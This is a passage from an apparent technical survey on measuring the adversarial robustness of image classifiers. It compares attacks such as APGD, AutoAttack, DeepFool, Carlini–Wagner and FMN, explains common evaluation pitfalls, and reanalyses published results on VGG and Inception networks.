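$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \alpha \, s_t + (1 - \eta)(x_t - x_{t-1}), \qquad \eta = 0.75,$$

where $s_t$ is the step direction, which in ℓ∞ is the sign of the gradient. The last term carries over a quarter of the previous movement, and this smooths out zigzags. APGD also pauses at a series of checkpoints to see whether the loss has been rising. If progress has stalled, it halves α and goes back to the best point it has found. The early steps are therefore long and cover a lot of ground, while the later ones refine the best result. The user has to choose only the number of steps.

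Croce and Hein's other change was to the loss. Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits. Take a network whose three largest logits are 9 for the true class, then 4 and 1. Multiplying every logit by 10 changes no prediction, but it shrinks the derivative of the loss with respect to the true logit from about 0.007 to about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

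$$L_{DLR} = - \frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it equals −5/8 before and after the multiplication, since the factor of 10 cancels. The loss becomes positive when the network makes an error.

How much these changes matter depends on the model. Sheatsley and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ budget that several attacks needed to push an MNIST classifier below 1% accuracy. APGD with DLR needed 0.24, BIM needed 0.28, and both PGD and APGD with cross-entropy needed 0.29. On that network, the loss made more difference than the adaptive step size, and the random start gave no advantage. But they ran every attack for 1,000 steps, and most had converged within 100, so even an attack with a poorly chosen step size had plenty of time to converge.

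### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

AutoAttack is the standard package for testing defences at a fixed budget. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks and designed it to run without tuning. The first two are APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps towards it. After causing an error, it moves the image part of the way back towards the original, $x \leftarrow \beta x + (1 - \beta) x_{orig}$, to make the change smaller. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error.

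The four attacks tend to fail for different reasons. Saturated probabilities can stall APGD when it uses the cross-entropy loss, but they affect the DLR loss much less. FAB doesn't maximise a loss over a fixed region, so it may succeed where APGD gets stuck. Square can still find errors when the gradient is useless. If it succeeds on many images where the other three failed, this suggests gradient masking.

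Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. This is strong evidence that the original evaluations were too weak, but it doesn't show that AutoAttack's numbers are close to the true robust accuracy, because the experiment had no lower bound to compare them with. AutoAttack also runs the same way on every defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that even the best existing attacks are not enough with default settings, because the designers of those attacks tuned them against older defences.

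AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and stops working on an image once one of them fools the model, so more robust models take more computation to evaluate. Scionis and colleagues found that, in ℓ∞ at the reference budgets, it used 192 forward and backward passes through the network on a model with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

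DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and jumps to where the nearest decision boundary would then be. For each wrong class k, let $g_k = z_y - z_k$ be the gap between the logits and $v_k = \nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$ the direction in which it closes fastest. The shortest ℓ2 change that closes the gap in the linear approximation is

$$\delta_k = \frac{g_k}{\|v_k\|_2^2} \, v_k, \qquad \|\delta_k\|_2 = \frac{g_k}{\|v_k\|_2}.$$

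DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance, applies the change and repeats from the new image until the label changes. In ℓ∞ the distance is $g_k / \|v_k\|_1$, the formula for a linear classifier from the theory section. For example, a gap $g_k$ of 6 and a gradient $v_k$ whose absolute values sum to 1,500 give a distance of 0.004, or about 1/255.

One DeepFool step would be exact for a linear network, but real networks usually require several. DeepFool stops at the first misclassification, so it never looks for a smaller perturbation afterward. Dong, Fu and colleagues allowed it up to 100 steps in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, the conference version of their benchmark. Each step also needs a separate gradient for every class considered, which means about 1,000 backward passes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that most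 evaluations overlook this computation. Implementations often consider only the ten or so most likely classes.

In tests on MNIST, DeepFool and FAB both cut accuracy steeply with almost no ℓ2 budget, but neither ever brought it below 1%. An evaluator who compared attacks only on the steep part of the curve would have ranked these two first, while one who compared only the budget needed to reach 1% would have ranked them last.

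The Carlini–Wagner attack puts the size of the change and the misclassification into one objective:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big( z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} z(x')_i, \; 0 \big).$$

The second term is positive while the network classifies the image correctly and zero once another class scores at least as high as the correct one. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and causes no error. If it is too large, the attack causes an error but changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search over c, solving the problem again for each value with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel.

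To keep pixels in range, the attack optimises a variable w and sets $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. But Sheatsley and colleagues found that ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST did worse with this substitution than without it. A likely reason is that tanh is almost flat near pure black and pure white, the colours of most MNIST pixels.

Fast minimum-norm (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021), resembles PGD with a changing budget. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes the loop as two alternating steps. The δ-step moves the image towards an error and projects the change onto the current radius. The ε-step then shrinks the radius if the image fools the network and increases it otherwise. FMN starts at the original image with no limit on the radius and sets the first limit when the image first fools the network.

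Suppose the size of that first successful change is 12/255. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) gives an initial adjustment rate of 0.05, so the radius shrinks by 5% to 11.4/255. After another success it shrinks to about 10.8/255, and if the attack fails there, it grows back to about 11.4/255. The rate falls over time, and the radius settles near the boundary. Throughout, the attack stores the smallest change that worked. Pintor reports that FMN finds smaller changes than existing attacks in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and is comparable with the best of them in ℓ2.

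APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies the same idea to APGD. It sets its first radius with a DeepFool-style linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. After a success it shrinks the radius towards the smallest change found so far, and otherwise it expands the radius. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and at checkpoints the attack still halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example. APGD was already one of the best attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and APGD-min spares evaluators from running it again for every point on a curve.

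### From attack results to a curve

A minimum-norm attack gives the entire curve from a single run per image. The evaluator records the size of the smallest successful change for each image, sorts these sizes and counts how many exceed each ε.

A fixed-budget attack answers only whether it can fool the network within one particular ε. The evaluator can run it at every budget on a grid, or can do a binary search on ε for each image, as Dong and colleagues did. Both methods produce a distance for each image, so the last step is the same:

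```
for each image (x, y):
    if C(x) ≠ y:
        d ← 0
    else if the attack is minimum-norm:
        d ← size of the smallest successful change (∞ if none)
    else:                                  # binary search on ε
        low ← 0;  high ← ε_max;  d ← ∞
        δ ← attack(x, y, ε_max)
        if C(x + δ) ≠ y:
            d ← ‖δ‖;  high ← d
            repeat B times:
                mid ← (low + high) / 2
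                δ ← attack(x, y, mid)
                if C(x + δ) ≠ y:  d ← ‖δ‖;  high ← d
                else:             low ← mid
accuracy(ε) ← share of images with d > ε
```

An infinite d means only that the attack found no adversarial example, so the curve for a fixed-budget attack must stop at ε_max. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the budget axis until accuracy reaches zero, because an attack with no limit on its budget should always succeed.

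Binary search assumes that an attack which fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one, but weak attacks can violate this assumption. If PGD fails on an image at 8/255 but would have succeeded at 5/255, the search moves upwards and never tries 5/255. FGSM is especially unreliable here, because its single long step can overshoot a region of misclassified inputs. This is presumably why Dong and colleagues ran a line search for FGSM before the binary search.

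A grid doesn't have this problem if the evaluator starts at the smallest budget. An image that fools the network at 4/255 also counts as a success at every larger budget, so the evaluator can drop it from later runs. This saves time and guarantees that the measured curve never rises. It also hides any rise in the raw results, which would have revealed a faulty attack, so it is worth running a few images independently at each budget.

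The table compares the total number of forward and backward passes each attack uses on one image that no attack fools before the end. The totals for the iterative attacks leave out the final label checks. The grid has 16 budgets, from 4/255 to 64/255 in steps of 4/255.

| Method | Calculation | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the grid | 1 gradient (2 passes) + 16 label checks | 18 |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the grid | 16 × 20 × 2 | 640 |
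| PGD, 20 steps, binary search with 8 runs | 8 × 20 × 2 | 320 |
| PGD, 100 steps and 10 restarts, on the grid | 16 × 10 × 100 × 2 | 32,000 |
| DeepFool, 100 steps, 10 classes | 100 × (1 + 10) | 1,100 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps, 9 values of c | 9 × 100 × 2 | 1,800 |
| FMN or APGD-min, 500 steps | 500 × 2 | 1,000 |

FGSM needs so little compute because its gradient doesn't depend on ε. The binary search takes half as much compute as the grid and locates each distance to within 0.5/255 instead of 4/255. The first of its 8 runs tests the full 64/255, and each of the other seven halves the interval. These compute figures don't measure the strength of the attacks. 20 steps of PGD may be far too few for a defended network, and the fourth row shows how much compute a more careful evaluation takes. Minimum-norm attacks have the greatest advantage when the plot needs many budgets. For a single point,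 a fixed-budget attack can use all its steps at that point's budget.

AutoAttack does not return distances that can be sorted to draw a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model, the reference budget and nine taken from the spread of distances their own attacks had found. They joined the points with straight lines, so the curve is interpolated between budgets and could miss a sudden drop.

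### Steps must be able to reach the budget

Each step of BIM or PGD in ℓ∞ changes a colour value by at most α, so T steps can change it by at most Tα. Ten steps of 1.6/255 can therefore change it by at most 16/255. If the evaluator raises ε to 32/255 without changing the other settings, BIM returns the same images as at 16/255. The accuracy curve is then flat beyond 16/255, and the images still classified correctly look robust to larger perturbations that the attack never tried.

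A random start doesn't solve this problem but can hide it, because the starting offset can already be as large as ε, so the final change may look big enough. An offset that starts at −32/255 can't get beyond −16/255 in those ten steps, even if the misclassification is at +32/255. The attack can cross the whole permitted range only if Tα, the number of steps times the step size, is at least 2ε.

A fixed step size is a bad choice at small budgets too. With α = 1.6/255 and ε = 1/255, a value that starts at its original level reaches the edge of the allowed range in one step, and the attack cannot make finer adjustments. The simplest fix is to make α proportional to ε. Dong and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.15ε for BIM, which lets each value move up to 3ε in total at every budget on the curve.

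An attack can need more steps than it takes to reach ε, because the gradient changes direction along the way. At a budget of 8/255, eight steps of one pixel level can reach the edge. Carlini and colleagues say white-box attacks with a step size of 1 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at this budget, and they cite a case that needed a million. Attacks on an undefended network can need far fewer iterations. Sheatsley and colleagues cite a result in which three BIM steps of 0.01 cut the accuracy of ImageNet models to about 2%. Settings that work perfectly on an undefended VGG can therefore be much too weak for the defended model on the same plot.

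### Convergence, restarts and the worst result per image

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack has run long enough. If accuracy drops, the attack had not converged. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a study of ensembles of adversarially trained networks, kept doubling until accuracy under attack stopped falling. For a curve, the check is needed at several budgets, because an attack that has converged at 2/255 may still be far from converging at 16/255, where it has a larger region to search. The right-hand side of the curve would then be too high.

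Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps at a fixed budget. These curves show whether a defence that withstands ten steps also withstands a hundred. Carlini and colleagues see little reason to care about defences that withstand only the shorter attack, as hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Restarting the attack from a new random offset protects against an unlucky starting point, and Carlini and colleagues say that at least ten restarts have proved effective. An evaluator can also aim the attack at particular wrong classes. An untargeted attack mostly lowers the correct class's score, while a targeted attack raises another class's score, and one may work where the other doesn't. Targeting all 999 wrong ImageNet classes would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues targeted only the nine to which the network assigned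 the highest probabilities.

Each image should be scored by its worst result across all these runs. Suppose two attacks each fool 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same. Together they fool 50 images, so the correct robust accuracy is 50%, because the attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. Each attack alone gives 60%, and so does their average. Applying the same rule at every budget gives the attack frontier from the theory section. Taking the lower of the two attacks' curves at each budget isn't enough, because it would still give 60% here.

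Carlini and colleagues add that this avoids unhelpful comparisons in which defence A does better against one attack and defence B does better against another. If one of the attacks is weak, the result against it is almost no evidence of which model is more robust.

### When the softmax saturates

Rounding can also make an attack fail when the network is very confident. Standard software stores numbers in 32-bit floating point, where $e^z$ overflows for a logit $z$ above about 88. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains that all the major deep learning frameworks prevent this overflow by subtracting the largest logit first. They can still lose precision when they compute the probabilities and then subtract the targets.

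Loss of precision starts to affect the attack when the true class's logit leads by about 17. The true class's probability then rounds to exactly 1, so the derivative with respect to its logit, which is that probability minus 1, becomes exactly zero. The derivatives for the other classes are tiny but not zero. The attack can still raise the logit of a wrong class, but it has no gradient for lowering the true one, so its direction is wrong. At a lead of about 104, the other derivatives also round to zero, and PGD stays at its starting point because it steps by the sign of the gradient, which is now zero.

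When the gradient is very small, the damage comes from digits lost before the attack takes the gradient's sign or divides by its length. The small size itself is harmless, because either operation removes the scale. Increasing α can't fix the problem because it doesn't restore the lost digits.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) identifies underflow and rounding as key causes of these errors and concludes that attacks using cross-entropy loss often overestimate robustness. Yu rescales the logits by a factor chosen to keep the errors small. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rescaled loss gave stronger attacks than cross-entropy, DLR or the Carlini–Wagner loss. All three datasets have smaller images than those VGG and Inception classify, so the tests don't show how large the gain would be on ImageNet.

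A simpler precaution is to skip the softmax and attack the difference between the true class's logit and the largest other logit. *Strength in Numbers* did this because each network in its ensembles applied its own softmax, which could have masked the gradients. If attacking the logit difference gives much lower accuracy than attacking the cross-entropy on the same model, saturation is the first thing to suspect.

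### Pixel scales for VGG and Inception

Pre-trained networks take inputs on different scales, so an evaluator has to convert ε to match. Most networks first compute (x − m)/s for each colour channel, where m is a mean and s a scale factor. The mean cancels when we subtract the original image from the attacked one, so a change of ε becomes ε/s.

The original VGG weights take pixels from 0 to 255 with only the mean colour subtracted, so a budget of 8 levels stays 8. The common TensorFlow version of Inception v3 takes values from −1 to 1. PyTorch's models usually take channels divided by the standard deviations of ImageNet colours, about 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue.

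| Input scale | One pixel level | Budget of 8/255 | Valid range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 8 | 0 to 255 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0314 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0627 | −1 to 1 |
| Mean/standard deviation, red | 0.0171 | 0.1370 | −2.12 to 2.25 |
| Mean/standard deviation, green | 0.0175 | 0.1401 | −2.04 to 2.43 |
| Mean/standard deviation, blue | 0.0174 | 0.1394 | −1.80 to 2.64 |

Using 0.0314 on every scale without converting it gives the attacker only 4 pixel levels on the scale from −1 to 1, and about 1.8 on the mean/standard-deviation scale. This stretches the curves to the right by factors of 2 and about 4.4, respectively, without otherwise changing their shape. If VGG uses the mean/standard-deviation scale and Inception uses the scale from −1 to 1, VGG could look more than twice as robust because of preprocessing alone.

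Clipping to the wrong range can lower accuracy even before an attack. If the code clips normalised inputs to between 0 and 1, it sets every pixel value below the mean to the mean. It is safest to build the normalisation into the model as its first layer. The attack then works on pixels from 0 to 1, and the chain rule converts the gradient to pixel units.

Image size also matters in ℓ2. The longest ℓ2 change within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about 12.2 for VGG's images and 16.2 for Inception's, and both figures double on the scale from −1 to 1. Scionis and colleagues give 3.0 as the usual ℓ2 reference budget for ImageNet. Spread evenly, a change of that length moves each colour value by about 2/255 at VGG's size but only 1.5/255 at Inception's, so the same ε doesn't allow quite the same attack on both networks. Dividing the channels by different standard deviations also distorts ℓ2 distances,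 so no single factor can convert them exactly.

An ordinary 8-bit image stores whole pixel levels, so an ℓ∞ budget below 1/255 permits no change to it. An attack in floating point can still find errors at these budgets, and accuracy may drop steeply before the budget reaches 1/255. The network does make these errors, but an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file can't use them.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

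Some layers behave differently in training and in use. Dropout, which VGG has between its fully connected layers, switches off random units during training and leaves them all on afterwards. If the evaluator leaves dropout active by mistake, the network's answer varies from run to run, clean accuracy usually drops, and each gradient is computed on a slightly different network. The noisy gradients weaken the attack, which raises the accuracy curve. But if the evaluator counts an image as broken as soon as any of several hundred passes gives a wrong label, some of those errors will come from dropout alone, which lowers the curve.

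Inception v3 uses batch normalisation throughout. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each layer with the mean and spread of the current batch, so the predicted label for one image depends on the other images tested with it, and changing the batch size could change the curve. Training mode also updates the stored averages on every forward pass. During a sweep, those averages gradually shift towards the statistics of attacked images, so the network tested at 16/255 differs from the one tested at 1/255.

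Evaluation mode switches dropout off and fixes the batch-normalisation averages at their values from training. In PyTorch a newly built network starts in training mode, so the evaluator has to switch it to evaluation mode explicitly. The attack can still differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels in this mode. A quick way to check the mode is to classify the clean images before and after the sweep, grouped into different batches. The logits should match apart from tiny rounding differences.

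## Experiments on undefended VGG and Inception networks

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked one pre-trained Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, varying the ℓ∞ budget up to 128 pixel levels out of 255. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose true class has the largest logit, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose true class has one of the five largest logits.

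### One step and many steps on Inception v3

Single-step FGSM cut top-1 accuracy by about half and top-5 accuracy by about 40% even at the smallest budgets. Both accuracies then stayed roughly constant up to a budget of about 32 pixel levels and declined slowly to almost zero at 128. The FGSM error rates quoted in the theory section, 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels, correspond to top-1 accuracies of 31–37%.

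*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), a follow-up by the same group, reports top-5 accuracy under a one-step attack for Inception v3 and a deeper version of it, both with standard training.

| Network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 94.0% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Deeper version | 94.4% | 63.3% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 59.5% |

Both networks were more accurate at 16 levels than at 8. True robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the attack at 16 levels must have failed on some images that it had broken at 8. Out of every 1,000 images, Inception v3 kept the true class in its top five for 551 at 8 levels and 572 at 16. The attack at 16 levels must therefore have failed on at least 21 images that it had broken at 8, plus one more for each image it broke only at 16.

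Images can come back because FGSM computes its direction only once, so all its versions of an image lie on one straight line. Let g(ε) be the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit at distance ε along that line. If the slope changes steadily, then

$$g(\epsilon) \approx g_0 - a\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2} b \epsilon^2,$$

where $g_0$ is the gap on the clean image, a is how fast it closes at first, and b is how fast that slope flattens. Take a = 3 and b = 1, with ε in pixel levels. An image with $g_0 = 4$ is misclassified only between 2 and 4 levels. An image with $g_0 = 6$ never is, because its gap bottoms out at 1.5 when ε = 3 and then widens again. Real networks are messier than a parabola, but a mix of such images is enough to produce a flat curve, or one that rises slightly.

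An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can change direction when the original one stops helping. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one pixel level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps at a budget of 4 and 20 at a budget of 16. Their iterative attack, BIM, beat FGSM up to a budget of about 48 levels, but it stopped improving as the budget grew. This may be partly because, at large budgets, it had only four more steps than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the allowed range. A variant that targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability made the network misclassify most images at fairly small budgets.

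FGSM's late fall towards zero has a different cause. Kurakin and colleagues point out that at high budgets it destroys the content of the image even for people. FGSM can therefore leave a network with lower accuracy than an iterative attack does at the largest budgets. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019), for example, FGSM at ε = 100 left VGG-16 with 0.0% accuracy and VGG-19 with 0.6%, while 100 iterative steps of size 1 left them with 1.6% and 2.0%. The percentages are multiples of about 0.2, which implies roughly 500 images, so the difference on VGG-16 is about eight images. Inception v3 scored 0.0% under both attacks. Because every network is so close to zero, these results don't show which family is more robust.

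### Accuracy and distance across 18 networks

The most useful comparison of the two families comes from Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*. They attacked 18 ImageNet networks, including VGG-16, VGG-19 and five from the Inception family. They drew 1,000 validation images at random and, for each network, excluded those it misclassified before any attack. For each remaining image, they used iterative FGSM to search for the smallest ℓ∞ change and the Carlini–Wagner attack to search for the smallest ℓ2 change.

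Both attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class and succeeded nearly every time. One-step FGSM reached the chosen class in under 3% of attempts at every setting, and larger budgets lowered its success rate. Because the attacks were targeted, the distances in this study overstate the minimum adversarial distance.

Su and colleagues found that the more accurate of their best networks needed smaller changes. They fitted

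$$d_\infty = \left[ 2.9 \ln(1 - \text{acc}) + 6.2 \right] \times 10^{-2},$$

where acc is top-1 accuracy and pixels run from 0 to 1. Halving the error rate therefore costs about 0.02 of ℓ∞ distance, or 5 pixel levels. The ℓ2 line has the same form, with 1.1 and 2.1 in place of 2.9 and 6.2 and a factor of $10^{-5}$. The table applies both equations to the six networks behind the fit, so its distances are points on the fitted lines and not the measurements themselves.

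| Network | Top-1 accuracy | ℓ∞ distance, in pixel levels | ℓ2 distance per pixel, × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 9.6 | 1.17 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1% | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 6.5 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 4.7 | 0.44 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 3.8 | 0.31 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 2.8 | 0.17 |

The fit is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks. Su and colleagues fitted only the networks on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other network beat on both accuracy and distance. Among such networks, distance must fall as accuracy rises, so the data could only determine how steep and how straight the line was. Some of the other networks are clear exceptions, such as MobileNet-0.50-160, which had an accuracy of only 59.1% and was still one of the most vulnerable. The ℓ∞ line also reaches a distance of zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, which later classifiers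 have exceeded, so it can't hold much beyond the networks in the study.

Each network was attacked only on the images it classified correctly, so a less accurate network may have had an easier set. To check for this selection effect, Su and colleagues repeated the attacks on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the trend held. It also held when they used the least likely class as the target, which they did in case accurate networks were merely confusing similar breeds of dog.

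An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Rozsa and colleagues ran three attacks, including FGSM, on eight networks, among them VGGs and two versions of GoogLeNet, the first Inception network. In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016), they concluded that the more accurate networks were generally more robust. The choice of attack could explain at least part of the disagreement. Whether a single-step attack like FGSM succeeds depends on how quickly the slope flattens as well as on the distance to the boundary, so a network can resist FGSM even when the boundary is close. The 2018 study is better evidence on this point because it searched for minimum distances. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) cited that study in support of a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness,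 but it reused the same measurements, so it isn't an independent replication.

Architecture affected robustness more than size did. Networks from the same family had similar distances regardless of depth or number of weights, although deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks were slightly more robust in ℓ∞. AlexNet was the most robust network overall, although VGG-16 has more than twice its 60 million weights.

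### How much of the VGG–Inception gap is real

On the fitted lines, fooling VGG-16 takes an ℓ∞ change 1.7 times as large as fooling Inception-ResNet-v2 does, and an ℓ2 change 2.3 times as large. Su and colleagues also computed CLEVER scores for 100 images, which estimate a lower bound on the change needed without running an attack. The ratio on the fitted line for these scores is only 1.3.

Part of the ℓ2 gap comes from the correction for input size. VGG-16 takes 224×224 images and Inception-ResNet-v2 takes 299×299, so Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels, which overcorrects. Changing all n colour values by the same amount c gives an ℓ2 length of $c\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by n leaves $c/\sqrt{n}$, which is 25% smaller at 299×299 than at 224×224. An equally faint change therefore makes the network with larger inputs look less robust. *Decision-Based Adversarial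 Attacks* (2017), which compares attacks on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, divides the squared distance by N instead. If N counts the colour values, this leaves c² at any image size.

Undoing the overcorrection reduces the Carlini–Wagner ratio from 2.3 to about 1.75, almost the same as in ℓ∞. The CLEVER ratio falls to 1.0. VGG is therefore harder to fool under both attacks, but CLEVER, which doesn't use an attack, shows no difference between the networks. I-FGSM and Carlini–Wagner only give upper bounds on distance and CLEVER is an estimate, so none of the three alone can establish which network is harder to fool.

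Inception v3 is not on the frontier, so the lines don't give its distance directly. Its top-1 accuracy was 78.0%, and the only frontier networks with higher accuracy are Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. At least one of them must have had a distance at least as large as Inception v3's, so Inception v3's distance was roughly 3.8 pixel levels or less in ℓ∞, compared with about 6.5 for VGG-16.

The curves of the two families probably cross. VGG-16 has lower clean accuracy, at 71.5% against 80.4% for Inception-ResNet-v2. If the fitted distances are means, multiplying them by clean accuracy gives the areas under the curves for this targeted attack, about 4.7 pixel levels for VGG-16 and 3.0 for Inception-ResNet-v2. A curve that starts lower but has more area under it must cross the other. Either network could therefore look better in a plot with only one budget, depending on the budget chosen.

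A ranking of networks by attack success at a fixed setting can also have little to do with distance. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting κ, which requires the target class's logit to lead by at least κ. At κ = 40 the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, although this network needed some of the smallest changes to be misclassified. Its logits cover a different range from those of other networks, so a lead of 40 is much harder to produce.

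None of this shows that parallel branches make a network fragile, because Su and colleagues didn't vary the families' design features separately.

### Inception v3 baselines from 2025

*The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2025) uses a pre-trained Inception v3 with a clean accuracy of 77.2% as the undefended baseline for a training method that limits how much information a network keeps about its input. FGSM, run on the whole validation set, failed on 31.1% of images at ε = 0.1 and on 32.3% at ε = 0.5. A preprint of the work, *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024), reports the same results as success rates of 68.9% and 67.7%. If these percentages cover only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy is lower, at about 24% and 25%.

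The size of the 0.1 and 0.5 budgets depends on the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 is 127.5 levels, where Kurakin and colleagues found almost no accuracy left. On the mean/standard-deviation scale, the two budgets are about 6 and 29 levels, which fall on the flat part of the FGSM curve, where top-1 accuracy was 31–37%. This reading fits far better. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which ran FGSM on VGG-19 and two other networks, raises a similar question about scale. It equates an ε of 2% with a change of about one pixel level, but 2% of 255 is about five levels, while 0.02 on the mean/standard-deviation scale is just over one.

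Weingarten and colleagues also ran a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack on 1% of the validation set, about 500 images, and report an average ℓ2 distance of 788 for the undefended network. This is plausible if pixel values run from 0 to 255, where it would be a typical change of 1.5 levels per colour value. It can't be an ordinary ℓ2 distance on a scale from 0 to 1, because changing a 299×299 image from completely black to completely white gives a distance of only 518. Without a confirmed unit, the figure can be used to compare networks within the study but not to place Inception v3 on another study's curve.

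### VGG-16 on cancer scans

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained VGG-16 networks to decide whether a lesion was malignant. They used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 lesions from mammograms and 4,000 from brain MRI, and held out a third of each set for testing. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM and PGD at a range of ℓ∞ budgets ε. Accuracy fell as ε grew for every attack and every type of scan. At ε = 0.004, about one pixel level when pixel values run from 0 to 1, PGD had the following effect.

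| Scan | Clean accuracy | Clean error | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| MRI | 92.4% | 7.6% | 7.65% |

In all three rows, accuracy under attack is almost exactly the clean error rate. With two classes, this happens if the attack flips nearly every answer, making the wrong ones right. An attack that raises the loss on the true label would leave wrong answers wrong. Joel and colleagues write their formulas with the true label, but their results look like those of an attack on the label the network predicted. The software they used, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, attacks the predicted label by default if the user supplies no labels.

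The three networks probably kept about 1% robust accuracy or less, if images misclassified before the attack still count as errors. When an attack changes every prediction, the most accurate network automatically appears the least robust, so that pattern in the table is not evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The same flipping affects the baseline for the study's defences. Joel and colleagues tested the defences on equal numbers of clean and BIM-attacked images, and the undefended networks scored 50.6%, 50.2% and 50.0%. A two-class network would score 50% on such a mixture if the attack flipped all its answers, whatever its clean accuracy. If the attack had flipped only the correct answers, the CT baseline would have been about 38%.

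### What an undefended curve is good for

An evaluator can test an attack on an undefended network before using it on a defence. Many small changes to each image should make an undefended network misclassify it, so an attack that leaves much of the accuracy intact at moderate budgets is too weak or has a bug. For example, three BIM steps of 0.01 should bring Inception v3 close to the 2% accuracy that Sheatsley and colleagues cite for ImageNet models. If accuracy stays at 30%, the evaluator should fix the attack before running it on anything else. An attack that passes this test may still be too weak to evaluate a defended network.

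The budgets need to be fine enough to show how accuracy falls. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) ran DeepFool on VGG-19 with 16,500 ImageNet images, 20 from each of 825 classes. The length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image vector varied by several orders of magnitude, with the smallest values around $10^{-7}$. For an image of medium brightness, that is about 200 times smaller than changing one colour value by one level. An ℓ∞ grid that starts at 4/255 would miss most of the drop in accuracy on such a network, so it makes sense to include budgets of 1/255 and below and to space them logarithmically.

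The undefended curve is also the baseline for a defence's gain, which is the vertical distance between the two curves at the same ε. In the experiments of Weingarten and colleagues, the best variant of their method withstood 46.6% of FGSM attacks at ε = 0.1, compared with 31.1% for plain Inception v3, a gain of 15.5 points. Its clean accuracy was about two points lower. An iterative attack would probably bring the baseline close to zero, and it might do the same to the new network. Weingarten and colleagues left tests with PGD and AutoAttack to future work, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain under those attacks.

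## Experiments on adversarially trained networks

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean images to 3.5% under attack. With training on PGD examples, it fell from 87.3% to 45.8%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points and raised accuracy at the training budget of 8/255 by about 42 points, so the two accuracy curves cross somewhere between zero and that budget. The adversarially trained network's accuracy keeps falling at larger budgets.

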